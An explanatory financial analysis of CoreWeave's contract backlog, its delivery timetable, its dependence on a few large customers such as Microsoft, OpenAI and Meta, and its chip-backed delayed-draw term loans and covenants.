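### Revenue, cash and profit

The example contract above, worth $220 million over four years, shows how backlog differs from revenue and cash. In this version, CoreWeave credits the $44 million prepayment against the final bills, as it usually does. The table leaves out the short delay between a month's service and its bill.

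| | RPO | Revenue so far | Cash received so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | $220 million | $0 | $44 million |
| After one year of service | $165 million | $55 million | $99 million |
| After two years | $110 million | $110 million | $154 million |
| After three years | $55 million | $165 million | $209 million |
| After four years | $0 | $220 million | $220 million |

Signing the contract immediately adds $220 million to remaining performance obligations (RPO) but nothing to revenue. The customer pays some of the cash before the revenue is recognized, so the last $55 million of RPO brings in only $11 million of new cash.

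CoreWeave has already billed customers for part of its remaining performance obligations (RPO). Deferred revenue, the liability for service billed in advance, was $4.1 billion at the end of 2024, or about 27% of RPO. By September 2025 it had grown to $5.3 billion, but RPO had reached about $50 billion, so the share had fallen to about 11%. Either the newer contracts required smaller prepayments relative to their value, or much of the money was not yet due. In both cases, a larger share of the cash depended on future delivery.

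Backlog also measures sales before costs. In the example, CoreWeave still has to pay $100 million for equipment and $66 million to run it, plus interest. Losses can therefore grow along with the backlog. RPO quadrupled in 2025, while the annual net loss rose from $863 million to $1.17 billion (Constellation Research, *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*, 2026). CoreWeave lost another $709 million in the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026). When the company raised its revenue forecast that November, one analyst still called it "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026).

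### Growth since 2023

CoreWeave's prospectus used remaining performance obligations (RPO), while its later announcements emphasised backlog, which is larger. The $15.1 billion figure for the end of 2024 is RPO and the $132.5 billion figure for September 2026 is backlog, but the change of measure accounts for only a small part of the increase.

| | RPO | Revenue backlog |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $9.9 billion | – |
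| December 2024 | $15.1 billion | – |
| June 2025 | – | about $30 billion |
| September 2025 | about $50 billion | $55.6 billion |
| December 2025 | $60.7 billion | $66.8 billion |
| March 2026 | – | $99.4 billion |
| June 2026 | – | $104.2 billion |
| September 2026 | – | $132.5 billion |

The change in the backlog understates new business because each quarter's revenue is subtracted from it. Adding that revenue back gives a rough figure for new contracts, less any cancellations or reductions. By this estimate, CoreWeave added about $7 billion of contracts in 2024 and about $50 billion in 2025.

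CoreWeave's contract additions vary widely from quarter to quarter. It gained about $7 billion of contracts in the second quarter of 2026 and about $32 billion in the third. CoreWeave warned in its prospectus that RPO would grow in steps, and might sometimes decline, because its customers make such large commitments. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, a contract with Meta for up to $14.2 billion and an expansion with OpenAI for up to $6.5 billion made up about three-quarters of the new business.

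One slow quarter is weak evidence of falling demand. Intrator described capacity as "sold out" when he presented the second-quarter results (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). A company with no spare machines can still sign large contracts, but only for capacity it will deliver later.

### What CoreWeave still has to build

A performance obligation is something the seller has to do. CoreWeave needs a finished building, an electricity supply, chips and the money to pay for them before it can deliver much of the capacity in its backlog.

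The size of the backlog shows that much of this capacity was not running in September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, or about $14.6 billion a year, so the backlog equalled nine years of revenue at that rate. At the end of 2024, RPO had equalled about five years of revenue. CoreWeave's contracts averaged about five years in length at the end of 2025. Even if every running contract had just begun, the capacity already in use would have accounted for only about $73 billion of the backlog.

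At least $59 billion, or 45% of the backlog, therefore depended on capacity that was not yet earning money, unless contracts had become much longer during 2026. The share was probably higher, because many running contracts were already partly complete. If they were halfway through on average, nearly three-quarters of the backlog depended on new capacity.

At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had over 850 megawatts of active power and about 3.1 gigawatts under contract, so it was using a little over a quarter of the power it had secured. It planned capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes, much of it to deliver contracts already in the backlog.

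### The timetable for delivery

In spring 2026, CoreWeave disclosed that it expected to record 36% of its contract backlog as revenue within 24 months and 75% within four years. The table applies those percentages to the March 2026 backlog and compares the result with the two earlier timetables, which cover remaining performance obligations (RPO).

| | December 2023 | December 2024 | March 2026 |
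|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $9.9 billion | $15.1 billion | $99.4 billion |
| Within 24 months | 41% | 54% | 36% |
| In months 25 to 48 | 40% | 42% | 39% |
| Later | 19% | 4% | 25% |
| Average yearly revenue, first two years | $2.0 billion | $4.1 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Average yearly revenue, next two years | $2.0 billion | $3.2 billion | $19.4 billion |

On the latest timetable, CoreWeave would recognize about $36 billion in revenue from these contracts between April 2026 and March 2028, $39 billion in the following two years and $25 billion after that. If the timetable's percentages applied only to remaining performance obligations (RPO), these amounts would be about a tenth lower.

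The backlog in March 2026 was more than six times RPO at the end of 2024, but the amount due within 24 months was only about four times as large. Longer contracts, which spread the same value over more years, explain part of the difference. The rest probably reflects capacity that would take longer to build.

CoreWeave recorded $2.58 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and $3.66 billion in the third. If all of that came from contracts in the March backlog, it still had to earn $29.5 billion from them over the next six quarters. That averages about $4.9 billion a quarter, about a third more than its third-quarter revenue. This increase requires a lot of construction, even though it is smaller than the 42% growth in revenue between the second and third quarters.

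In the second half of 2025, CoreWeave's revenue ran at $9 billion to $10 billion a year per gigawatt of active power. At that ratio, revenue of $17.9 billion a year from April 2026 to March 2028 would require an average of roughly 1.8 to 2.0 gigawatts of active power. That is at least double what CoreWeave had active at the end of 2025, but less than the 3.1 gigawatts it had under contract. Revenue per gigawatt may be higher or lower with newer chips.

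Applying the same percentages to the September 2026 backlog gives revenue of about $24 billion a year over the first two years. This estimate is probably too high, because CoreWeave signed about a quarter of that backlog in the third quarter, and customers with the newest contracts are likely to wait longest for their capacity.

None of these figures is a forecast of total revenue. CoreWeave will also earn money from on-demand rental and from contracts it has not yet signed, and it may be late in delivering on some existing contracts.

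### The delivery delay of late 2025

In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year to between $5.05 billion and $5.15 billion because a data-centre developer had fallen behind schedule. The new midpoint was less than 3% below the earlier one of $5.25 billion.

In the same announcement, CoreWeave reported that its backlog had nearly doubled in three months to $55.6 billion, above the $50 billion that Fortune described as Wall Street's benchmark. Most of the increase came from new contracts. The delayed contract stayed in the backlog at its full value because the customer had accepted later dates, but its revenue moved from 2025 to later years.

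If the customer had insisted on the original end date, CoreWeave would have had to reduce its RPO, unless its estimate already allowed for the delay.

A delay costs CoreWeave money even when the customer agrees to it. At 10% interest, a six-month postponement reduces the present value of a contract's future payments by about 5% but leaves the backlog unchanged. CoreWeave may also have to pay rent and interest during the delay.

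The delay affected spending plans much more than revenue. Fortune reported that CoreWeave cut its forecast for 2025 capital expenditure from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. Machines installed in the last weeks of a year add little to that year's revenue, but their whole cost counts as that year's capital expenditure. A company can therefore postpone a lot of capacity while cutting its revenue forecast only slightly.

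CoreWeave quickly made up part of the shortfall. Active power rose more than 40%, from about 590 megawatts in September to over 850 in December. Revenue rose only 15% between the third and fourth quarters, which suggests that much of the new power arrived late in the quarter or did not yet have machines to use it. Revenue for the year was $5.13 billion, within the reduced forecast but $120 million below the midpoint of the earlier one.

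In its annual report, filed in March 2026, CoreWeave disclosed that it faced a proposed securities class action, in which investors typically claim that a company misled them, and two derivative suits, which shareholders bring on a company's behalf, usually against its directors or executives. The suits alone are weak evidence that CoreWeave misled anyone, because shareholders often sue after a company's share price falls sharply. CoreWeave warned that legal proceedings could be costly whatever their outcome.

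### How earlier backlog turned out

At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had $15.1 billion of remaining performance obligations (RPO) and expected to recognize 54% of it, about $8.2 billion, as revenue during 2025 and 2026. It recorded $5.13 billion of revenue in 2025. In November, according to trend.at, it raised its 2026 revenue forecast from $12.4–13.2 billion to $13.0–13.3 billion. If the forecast holds, revenue for the two years will exceed $18 billion, more than twice the $8.2 billion expected from the RPO.

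This comparison makes the timetable look more reliable than the evidence supports, because the $18 billion includes revenue from contracts that CoreWeave signed after 2024. The revenue totals do not separate old contracts from new ones, so some of the old contracts could have fallen behind schedule while new ones more than made up the difference.

The first half of 2025 is a fairer test because CoreWeave had little time to buy and install equipment for new customers, so most of its revenue probably came from contracts it already had at the end of 2024. Revenue for the half was $2.19 billion. If 4% of that came from on-demand rental, as in 2024, contracts brought in $2.1 billion, or about 26% of the two-year amount in the first six of the 24 months. Revenue normally starts slowly as new capacity comes into use, so this pace suggests that the old contracts were on schedule or slightly ahead.

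The test is less informative after June 2025 because new contracts contributed more revenue. Still, even if all 2025 revenue had come from the old contracts, they would have needed to supply only another $3 billion in 2026, less than a quarter of that year's expected revenue.

The timetable from the end of 2023 gives a similar result. CoreWeave expected its existing contracts to bring in about $4.1 billion in revenue over 2024 and 2025, and its total revenue for those years was $7.0 billion.

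CoreWeave has so far had one publicised delay, and there is no sign that it has lost a large amount of contracted revenue. But customers wanted more chips than the company could supply during this period, so they had little reason to abandon their contracts. CoreWeave also had less to deliver. Its timetable for turning the backlog into revenue required about $4.1 billion a year at the end of 2024, while the one from spring 2026 requires $17.9 billion a year.

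## Dependence on a few customers

In 2025, Microsoft alone provided two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue. Customer concentration, the share of a company's business that comes from its largest customers, depends on which part of the business one counts.

### Revenue, backlog and loan income

A customer's share of past revenue is the best documented measure of dependence, because American companies must disclose each customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue. Each customer's share of the backlog better shows which customers CoreWeave will depend on in a few years.

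Lenders need to measure customer concentration within each subsidiary, because CoreWeave borrows much of its money through subsidiaries that have their own chips and contracts. Suppose one subsidiary serves a single start-up that provides 5% of the whole company's revenue. The start-up is a minor customer to shareholders, but the subsidiary's lender relies on it for all loan payments unless CoreWeave itself covers them.

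### Microsoft's share of revenue

The annual percentages below come from CoreWeave's annual report for 2025, as quoted in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*. The quarterly percentages come from CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026. The dollar amounts are those percentages multiplied by total revenue.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest customer (Microsoft) | 35% | 62% | 67% | 72% | 45% |
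| Second-largest customer | 21% | 15% | under 10% | under 10% | 20% |
| Revenue from Microsoft | $80 million | $1.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Revenue from all others | $150 million | $0.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion |

CoreWeave's top two customers provided 77% of its revenue in 2024. In 2023, its top three provided 73%, including 17% from the third.

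CoreWeave's quarterly report identifies its largest customer only as "Customer A", but it must be Microsoft. Customer A paid about $707 million in the first quarter of 2025, nearly 14% of CoreWeave's revenue for the whole year, and no customer except Microsoft accounted for 10% of that revenue. The report does not name the second customer either. OpenAI and Meta are the most likely candidates.

Microsoft's share fell sharply between the two quarters even though its payments grew by about a third. Revenue from everyone else roughly quadrupled.

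At the end of March 2026, Microsoft accounted for 39% of what customers owed CoreWeave. Another customer accounted for 22%, or about $470 million, although it had provided less than 10% of the quarter's revenue. It owed more than twice the most it could have contributed in revenue that quarter, probably because CoreWeave had billed it in advance for capacity it was still building.

### Why the backlog spread out first

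A new contract counts towards the backlog at once but towards revenue only later. Suppose an old customer pays $10 million a year and has two years left on its contract, while a new customer has signed a five-year contract for $10 million a year, starting next year. The old customer provides all of this year's revenue but only 29% of the backlog ($20 million of $70 million).

In November 2025, no customer accounted for more than about 35% of CoreWeave's backlog, down from about 50%, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave preps for monster capex growth in 2026*. But Microsoft's share of revenue for the year was still rising.

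As CoreWeave delivers the newer contracts, its revenue should become spread among customers more like its backlog. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Nitin Agrawal, the chief financial officer, said that customers had begun receiving capacity under contracts that made up more than half of the backlog. He expected the figure to pass two-thirds by the end of the year. However, one very large order could concentrate the backlog again.

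### The large contracts

CoreWeave has announced most of its largest contracts individually. Microsoft is missing from the table because it places separate orders under its 2023 agreement.

| Customer | Announced | Amount | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | up to $11.9 billion | October 2030 |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | up to $4 billion | April 2029 |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | up to $6.5 billion | May 2031 |
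| Meta | September 2025 | up to $14.2 billion | December 2031 |
| Meta | April 2026 | about $21 billion | December 2032 |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | not announced | several years |
| Jane Street | April 2026 | about $6 billion | not announced |

Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Jane Street is a trading firm. Jane Street, OpenAI and others also hold CoreWeave shares. The table leaves out more than $25 billion of commitments that CoreWeave added in the first weeks of the third quarter of 2026.

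OpenAI's three contracts with CoreWeave are worth up to $22.4 billion in total, or 40% of CoreWeave's $55.6 billion backlog in September 2025. However, CoreWeave reported that its largest customer made up about 35% of the backlog. OpenAI had received too little service by then to explain the difference, so CoreWeave seems to have counted less than the contracts' maximum value.

By June 2026 the announced amounts for Meta equalled about a third of the backlog, and those for OpenAI about a fifth. CoreWeave therefore probably no longer depends most on Microsoft for future revenue.

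### The dispute over Microsoft's orders

On 6 March 2025, three weeks before the share offering, the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that Microsoft had withdrawn from some of its commitments to CoreWeave because of delivery problems and missed deadlines. The sources said Microsoft still had other contracts with the company. CoreWeave denied the report, saying that no customer had cancelled a contract or withdrawn from a commitment.

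Semafor, a news site, gave a different account later that month, reporting that Microsoft had decided not to use an option to buy nearly $12 billion of more capacity and that OpenAI had taken the capacity instead.

If Semafor was right, CoreWeave's denial was accurate, because a customer that lets an option lapse breaks no commitment and the lapse does not reduce the backlog. But the denial left out something important, that CoreWeave had lost an order it might have hoped for from its largest customer. The OpenAI contract fits this account well. It was worth up to $11.9 billion, and the companies signed it on 7 March, the day after the Financial Times report.

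Microsoft did not abandon CoreWeave, as its payments nearly tripled in 2025. But most of the 2025 revenue probably came from orders Microsoft had placed earlier, so the increase doesn't show what it had planned to buy. Either way, CoreWeave had to rely on OpenAI for its next large contract, and OpenAI was much less certain to be able to pay.

### What losing Microsoft would cost

The argument against relying on a few large customers is that they can build their own data centres, can demand lower prices when their contracts end, and may run out of money. Any supplier faces these risks to some degree, but they are worse for one with few customers because, if it loses one, the rest may not bring in enough to pay its fixed costs.

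CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show operating expenses of about $920 million, excluding depreciation and share-based pay, and net interest of $536 million. If Microsoft had paid nothing that quarter, the other customers' $1.14 billion would have left CoreWeave about $315 million short of covering these costs.

If its costs had stayed the same, CoreWeave would have had to replace about a third of Microsoft's payments to close that gap. It would still have had nothing left to repay debt, and it repaid $1.3 billion in the quarter.

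### Building instead of renting

Microsoft and Meta already build data centres on a large scale, and they need CoreWeave only while renting is faster or cheaper than building.

CoreWeave's largest customers have so far kept signing new contracts. CoreWeave (2025) told investors that by November 2025 it had signed a sixth contract with one leading hyperscaler, and that nine of its ten largest customers had signed more than once. Meta placed an even larger order in 2026. Take-or-pay terms also require customers to pay until their contracts end.

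These orders are good evidence that a company able to build its own data centers may still rent. They are weaker evidence about what happens when chips and power become easier to get, since they all date from a shortage. A hyperscaler with too much capacity would probably give up rented clusters before its own, because it can let a lease-like contract expire at no cost but has already paid for its buildings.

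CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, says another customer could use the machines if one backed out. He told analysts in November 2025 that "the infrastructure is fungible" and suits both training and inference. He is probably right about the technology, but whether another customer would take a cluster built for Microsoft, and at what price, depends on how many other clusters are unused at the time.

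### Prices at renewal

A customer that rents a large share of CoreWeave's machines should be able to bargain hard when its contract ends. If the customer left, CoreWeave would have to find new renters for thousands of GPUs at once, and could lose months of income from them in the meantime.

However, CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July 2026, and it signed a contract into 2029 for A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Agrawal said older chips rented for at least as much as they had a year earlier. He also expected the contracts signed in the second quarter to earn margins 5 to 10 percentage points above those of recent quarters.

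But few contracts have come up for renewal. Agrawal described the capacity involved as "a very limited part of our fleet", and the A100 contract is one example that management chose to mention. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated* leaves open whether anyone will pay meaningful rates in 2029 for the chips Microsoft was renting in 2025. Microsoft's 2023 orders would end between 2025 and 2028 if they ran for the typical two to five years, so a better test of renewals may come soon.

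CoreWeave can survive a low renewal price if the first contract has already repaid the loan for the equipment. Agrawal told investors that a typical five-year contract repays the loan and leaves some cash. The shorter contracts that were usual before 2025 leave less margin for repaying the loan, as the earlier calculation for a four-year contract showed.

### Which customers can pay

Microsoft and Meta could pay CoreWeave from the cash their operations already generate. Microsoft had operating cash flow of about $136 billion in the year to June 2025, and its payments to CoreWeave in 2025 came to less than 3% of that. Meta had operating cash flow of about $116 billion in 2025, and its two announced orders with CoreWeave average roughly $5 billion a year, or about 4% of that. Both companies spend heavily on their own data centres, but they could cut that spending long before they had to default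 on a contract.

Anthropic's finances improved quickly in 2026. Its operating loss was more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and that its operations produced $3.9 billion in cash. Its net loss for the half was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the higher value of its convertible notes, and that charge is a poor guide to whether the company can pay its bills.

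Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter. In November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

Anthropic, however, has committed to buy $518 billion of computing power. Most of this must come from companies other than CoreWeave, whose whole backlog was only a quarter of that amount. If Anthropic had to pay the total evenly over ten years, it would owe about $52 billion a year, or about three-quarters of its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Its revenue would no longer cover the payments if it fell by a third, but if it doubled again, the payments would take up only about 38% of it.

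OpenAI is harder to judge. It was still a private company when CoreWeave singled it out in its 2025 annual report as an example of credit risk. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and its revenue at over $20 billion a year. On those figures, it owed suppliers an average of $175 billion a year, almost nine times its revenue, and would have had to grow enormously or keep raising money from investors. The figures are a year old, and Anthropic's accounts show how fast an AI developer's revenue can grow in a year.

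CoreWeave accounts for less than 2% of the commitments Altman described. OpenAI could easily afford CoreWeave's bills if it had no others, so the danger is that its obligations to other suppliers leave it unable to pay CoreWeave, or that it asks all its suppliers for easier terms at once.

The customers most able to pay CoreWeave are also the most able to do without it. The main risk with Microsoft is that it will not renew its contracts when they end, while OpenAI and Anthropic could become unable to pay during theirs.

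### How more customers can add risk

CoreWeave presents its growing list of customers as a sign of safety. The number of customers paying it more than $100 million a year had tripled by late 2025, and management listed the AI start-ups Poolside and Periodic Labs among the new ones in the *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). But the company also warns in its annual report that some new customers will be young or private companies with a higher risk of insolvency.

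A supplier with more customers can still be at greater risk. In an invented example, one supplier earns $100 million a year from a single customer that has a 0.1% chance of failing in any year. Another earns the same amount from ten start-ups, each of which pays $10 million a year and has an 8% chance of failing in any year.

If the start-ups fail independently of one another, the second supplier loses far more on average than the first but is very unlikely to lose half its income in one year. Such a large loss becomes more likely if the start-ups all depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a bad year. Each start-up has a 60% chance of failing in a bad year and about a 5.3% chance in any other year, so its overall risk is still 8%.

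| | One strong customer | Ten start-ups, independent | Ten start-ups, linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income lost per year | $0.1 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Chance of losing at least half in a year | 0.1% | 0.06% | 4% |

With linked failures, the supplier with ten customers is about forty times as likely to lose half its income as the supplier with one.

CoreWeave's customers are linked to one another to some extent. The AI developers among them sell similar products and raise money from many of the same kinds of investors. They also depend on the hyperscalers. Nolan reported, for example, that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

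Customers that earn their money outside AI reduce the risk more than AI companies do. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave added Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, and two trading firms, Flow Traders and IMC. It also expanded its business with Hudson River Trading, another trading firm. Jane Street's $6 billion contract is by far the largest of this kind with an announced value, but it equals less than 6% of CoreWeave's June 2026 backlog.

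Smaller customers can also pay CoreWeave to run AI models for them, without reserving a cluster. Contracts for this service grew from $1 million to more than $100 million a year within a few months of its launch, and CoreWeave expected at least $250 million by the end of 2026. It expected total annualized revenue of $18.5 billion to $19.5 billion by then, of which $250 million would be a little over 1%.

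## Loans secured on chips and contracts

CoreWeave pays for much of the equipment behind its large contracts with delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs). The borrower draws a DDTL in stages as it buys machines, up to an agreed maximum, so it doesn't pay full interest on money it cannot use yet. CoreWeave signed seven of these loans between July 2023 and August 2026. It owed about $17.6 billion on them at the end of September 2026, according to balances that *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) took from the company's filings. CoreWeave set the terms of an eighth loan in December.

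### How the money moves

A typical loan works like this:

1. CoreWeave signs a contract with a customer and sets up a subsidiary for the deal, known as a special-purpose vehicle.
2. The subsidiary takes on the customer contract and buys the chips from the parent company, CoreWeave, Inc.
3. Lenders advance the subsidiary part of the equipment's cost, from 60% to 90% on the first seven loans. The parent has to find the rest.
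4. The customer pays into an account reserved for the deal. That money goes first to running costs and to the interest and repayments due on the loan.
5. Whatever is left goes to the parent, which needs it for overheads, interest on its own bonds and its share of the next deal's equipment.

The loan is secured, meaning that the lenders can take specified property, called collateral, if the subsidiary defaults. The collateral includes the chips, the customer contract and the shares of the subsidiary itself. Taking the shares gives the lenders control of a company that already has the machines and the customer, so they don't have to remove thousands of servers from a building.

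Most of the loans charge a fixed margin on top of the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government debt. The borrower's interest rate therefore changes when SOFR does. If SOFR is 4% and the margin is 2.25 percentage points, the borrower pays 6.25%. Lenders usually state margins in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so 2.25 percentage points is 225 basis points.

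### Mortgages, bonds and project finance

AI chips lose value quickly, unlike a house, which usually outlasts its mortgage and may gain value. A lender therefore wants most of its money back within about five years, and relies more on payments from the compute provider's customer than on the chips' resale price.

An ordinary corporate bond is a debt of the whole company. Its holders usually have no claim on particular assets, and the company typically repays the full amount all at once when the bond matures. A lender on a delayed-draw term loan (DDTL) has first claim on the income from one contract and gets its money back gradually.

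Loans secured on chips and contracts most closely resemble project finance, in which a developer might create a company to own one power station, sign a long contract to sell the electricity and borrow against that contract. Proximo's deal listing *CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, LLC* classes CoreWeave's March 2026 loan as project and infrastructure finance and links it to four data centres. But a power station can run for decades after its loan ends. Lenders to a finished project also often have no claim on the developer, whereas CoreWeave's early lenders had a claim on the parent company.

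### The loans of 2023 and 2024

Magnetar and another investment firm, Blackstone, led the lending on the first two DDTLs. CoreWeave described both in its prospectus.

| | DDTL 1.0 | DDTL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Maximum | $2.3 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Owed at the end of 2024 | $2.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Margin over SOFR | 9.62 points | 6 to 13 points |
| Effective interest rate | 15% | 11% |
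| Repayments | quarterly | quarterly from October 2025 |
| Final repayment | March 2028 | five years after each draw |
| Collateral | the subsidiary's assets and shares | the subsidiary's assets and shares |
| Parent guarantee | yes | yes |

The effective rate includes fees as well as interest. On DDTL 2.0, for example, lenders took 1.5% of each draw, which would come to $114 million if CoreWeave drew the full amount.

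The interest margin on DDTL 2.0 and the share of equipment costs that lenders would advance both depended on the credit rating of the customer whose contract the loan financed. According to Cape Fear Advisors, lenders would advance 90% of the cost for customers with an investment-grade rating, which marks a relatively low risk of default, and 60% for those without one. For customers without that rating, CoreWeave therefore paid a higher margin and had to cover 40% of the equipment's cost itself, rather than 10%.

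CoreWeave could not cheaply replace these loans when it could borrow at lower rates. To repay DDTL 1.0 early, it had to pay the lenders most of the interest they would have earned up to a set date, plus 1% of the amount repaid. These terms probably help explain why it still owed $1.1 billion on that loan in September 2026, when new lenders were charging much less.

CoreWeave had $8.0 billion of debt at the end of 2024, the last balance-sheet date before the listing. The two delayed-draw term loans made up nearly three-quarters of it. The rest was a $1.0 billion loan to the parent company and $1.2 billion of financing from an equipment manufacturer. About 70% of the total was due within two years, despite the five-year terms. CoreWeave paid $941 million in interest and repayments in 2024, about a third of the cash its operations produced before interest.

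### Covenants

A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement to do or avoid certain things until the loan is repaid. The subsidiaries promised to limit their other borrowing, asset sales and dividends, and the parent's guarantees also restricted the parent's borrowing.

Other covenants set numerical tests. From January 2026, the DDTL 2.0 subsidiary had to show that the cash it expected from its contracts was at least 1.4 times the loan payments due. At exactly 1.4 times, contract cash could fall by about 29% and still cover the payments. Customers without an investment-grade rating could account for no more than 35% of the subsidiary's equipment or of its expected contract cash. The subsidiary also had to keep a minimum amount of cash.

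The illustrative contract used earlier produces $27.5 million a year after running costs, against a loan payment of $17.7 million. If the lender measures cash this way, the ratio is 1.55 and the contract passes. The version with CoreWeave's claimed payback of 2.5 years fails because its cash doesn't cover the loan payment. For that version to reach a ratio of 1.4, the lender would have to cut the loan from $69 million to about $44 million, and CoreWeave would have to find the other $25 million. The test therefore limits how much of its growth CoreWeave can finance with these loans.

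The same ratio helps set the repayments on DDTL 2.0. Each quarter, CoreWeave must pay down the loan until expected contract cash again covers the remaining payments 1.4 times, or until the loan is small enough relative to the depreciated cost of the equipment, whichever requires the larger payment. A drop in the cash the subsidiary expects from a contract can therefore increase the repayment it owes. CoreWeave repaid $1.8 billion of this loan in the first half of 2026 and $394 million in the third quarter. The four newest of the seven loans follow monthly schedules fixed at signing, which makes payments easier to predict. However, CoreWeave removed the schedules from the agreements it published.

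### What a breach could have triggered

A borrower that breaks a covenant can be in default even if it has never missed a payment. Unless the borrower fixes the breach or the lenders waive it, the lenders can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan and seize the collateral.

CoreWeave would have struggled to meet such a demand when it listed. It had $1.4 billion of unrestricted cash and marketable securities, against $8.0 billion of debt. Its loan agreements also contained cross-default clauses, under which a default on certain other debts counted as a default on the loan itself, so a breach by one subsidiary could have put other loans in default. The parent company had guaranteed both delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs). Certain adverse events affecting a major customer contract could also have put the subsidiary in default.

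The parent's bank credit line required it to keep its debt, minus cash, at or below six times its annual adjusted EBITDA. It also needed at least $1.0 billion of contracted revenue, with contracts from customers below investment grade counting for only three-quarters of their value.

CoreWeave warned investors that it might fail to obtain a waiver if it broke a covenant. Lenders often have reason to grant one, because if they seized the chips, they would have to run a data centre or find someone who could. But they can ask for fees or stricter terms in return, and a borrower short of cash has little power to refuse.

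### Changes in price since 2024

The table shows the first two loans and the ones from 2026. The ratings come from Moody's, DBRS and Fitch, agencies that grade how likely borrowers are to repay.

| Loan | Date | Maximum | Margin over SOFR | Customers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | July 2023 | $2.3 billion | 9.62 points | – | – |
| DDTL 2.0 | May 2024 | $7.6 billion | 6 to 13 points | mixed | – |
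| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | Meta | A3, A (low) |
| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points | two below investment grade | Ba2, BB+ |
| DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 5.50 points | mostly shorter contracts | Ba2, BB+ |
| DDTL 4.5 | December 2026 | $4.3 billion | 3.00 points | Meta | A− expected |

The table omits two loans. DDTL 3.0, a $2.6 billion loan announced in July 2025, paid for equipment to serve OpenAI (CoreWeave, 2025). CoreWeave owed another $2.5 billion on DDTL 2.1 in September 2026.

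Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, told Fortune (2026) that lenders were becoming more comfortable with neoclouds, citing the better rates and ratings on CoreWeave's successive loans. The fall from 9.62 points to 2.25 exaggerates the change, because DDTL 4.0 relied on an unusually strong customer. In a fairer comparison of loans backed by similar customers, the rate CoreWeave paid fell from at least 6 points in 2024 to 2.25 by May 2026 for customers with investment-grade ratings, and from up to 13 points to 4.50 for those without. Lenders had become much more willing to lend against both kinds of contract, which supports Yang's view.

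CoreWeave's borrowing costs rose again after May. They rose on DDTL 5.5 partly because its customer contracts end before the loan does. The contracts last about three years on average and the loan about five, whereas contracts behind earlier loans ran until the debt was due, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal instalments over five years at 9.5% interest, it would still owe about 45% of it after three. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) points out that lenders then depend on customers renewing or on CoreWeave finding others at similar prices.

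The lenders accepted the renewal risk in this deal, which CoreWeave presented as a sign of their confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. But they charged a percentage point more than on DDTL 5.0 and had a guarantee from the parent. Shorter contracts can bring in more money early on. In November, Intrator said they earned more than $40 million a year per megawatt, compared with $20 million to $25 million for four- and five-year contracts. At those prices, three years of a short contract would bring in about as much as five years of a long one. But lenders benefit only if the extra money reaches them before the parent spends it.

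The two Meta loans are easier to compare because both last six years and DDTL 4.5's expected rating is equivalent to DDTL 4.0's. DDTL 4.5's margin is 75 basis points higher, which on $4.3 billion costs CoreWeave about $33 million more a year until it starts repaying. Lenders also paid 98.75 cents for each dollar of DDTL 4.5, so CoreWeave receives about $54 million less than it owes.

Demand was still strong. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) put investors' orders above $10 billion, while EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) put them above $8 billion. The orders let CoreWeave cut the margin by 25 basis points from the level first discussed. Lenders may have asked for more than in March because they trusted CoreWeave less, or because AI debt in general had become more expensive. The loan's terms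 don't show which mattered more.

### What an investment-grade rating judges

DDTL 4.0 was the first investment-grade financing secured on AI computing equipment and a customer contract, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on it. Its ratings are three steps above the lowest investment grade. They are a judgement of whether a CoreWeave subsidiary will repay this loan on time, and are little help in assessing whether CoreWeave itself can pay its other debts or whether its shares are worth buying.

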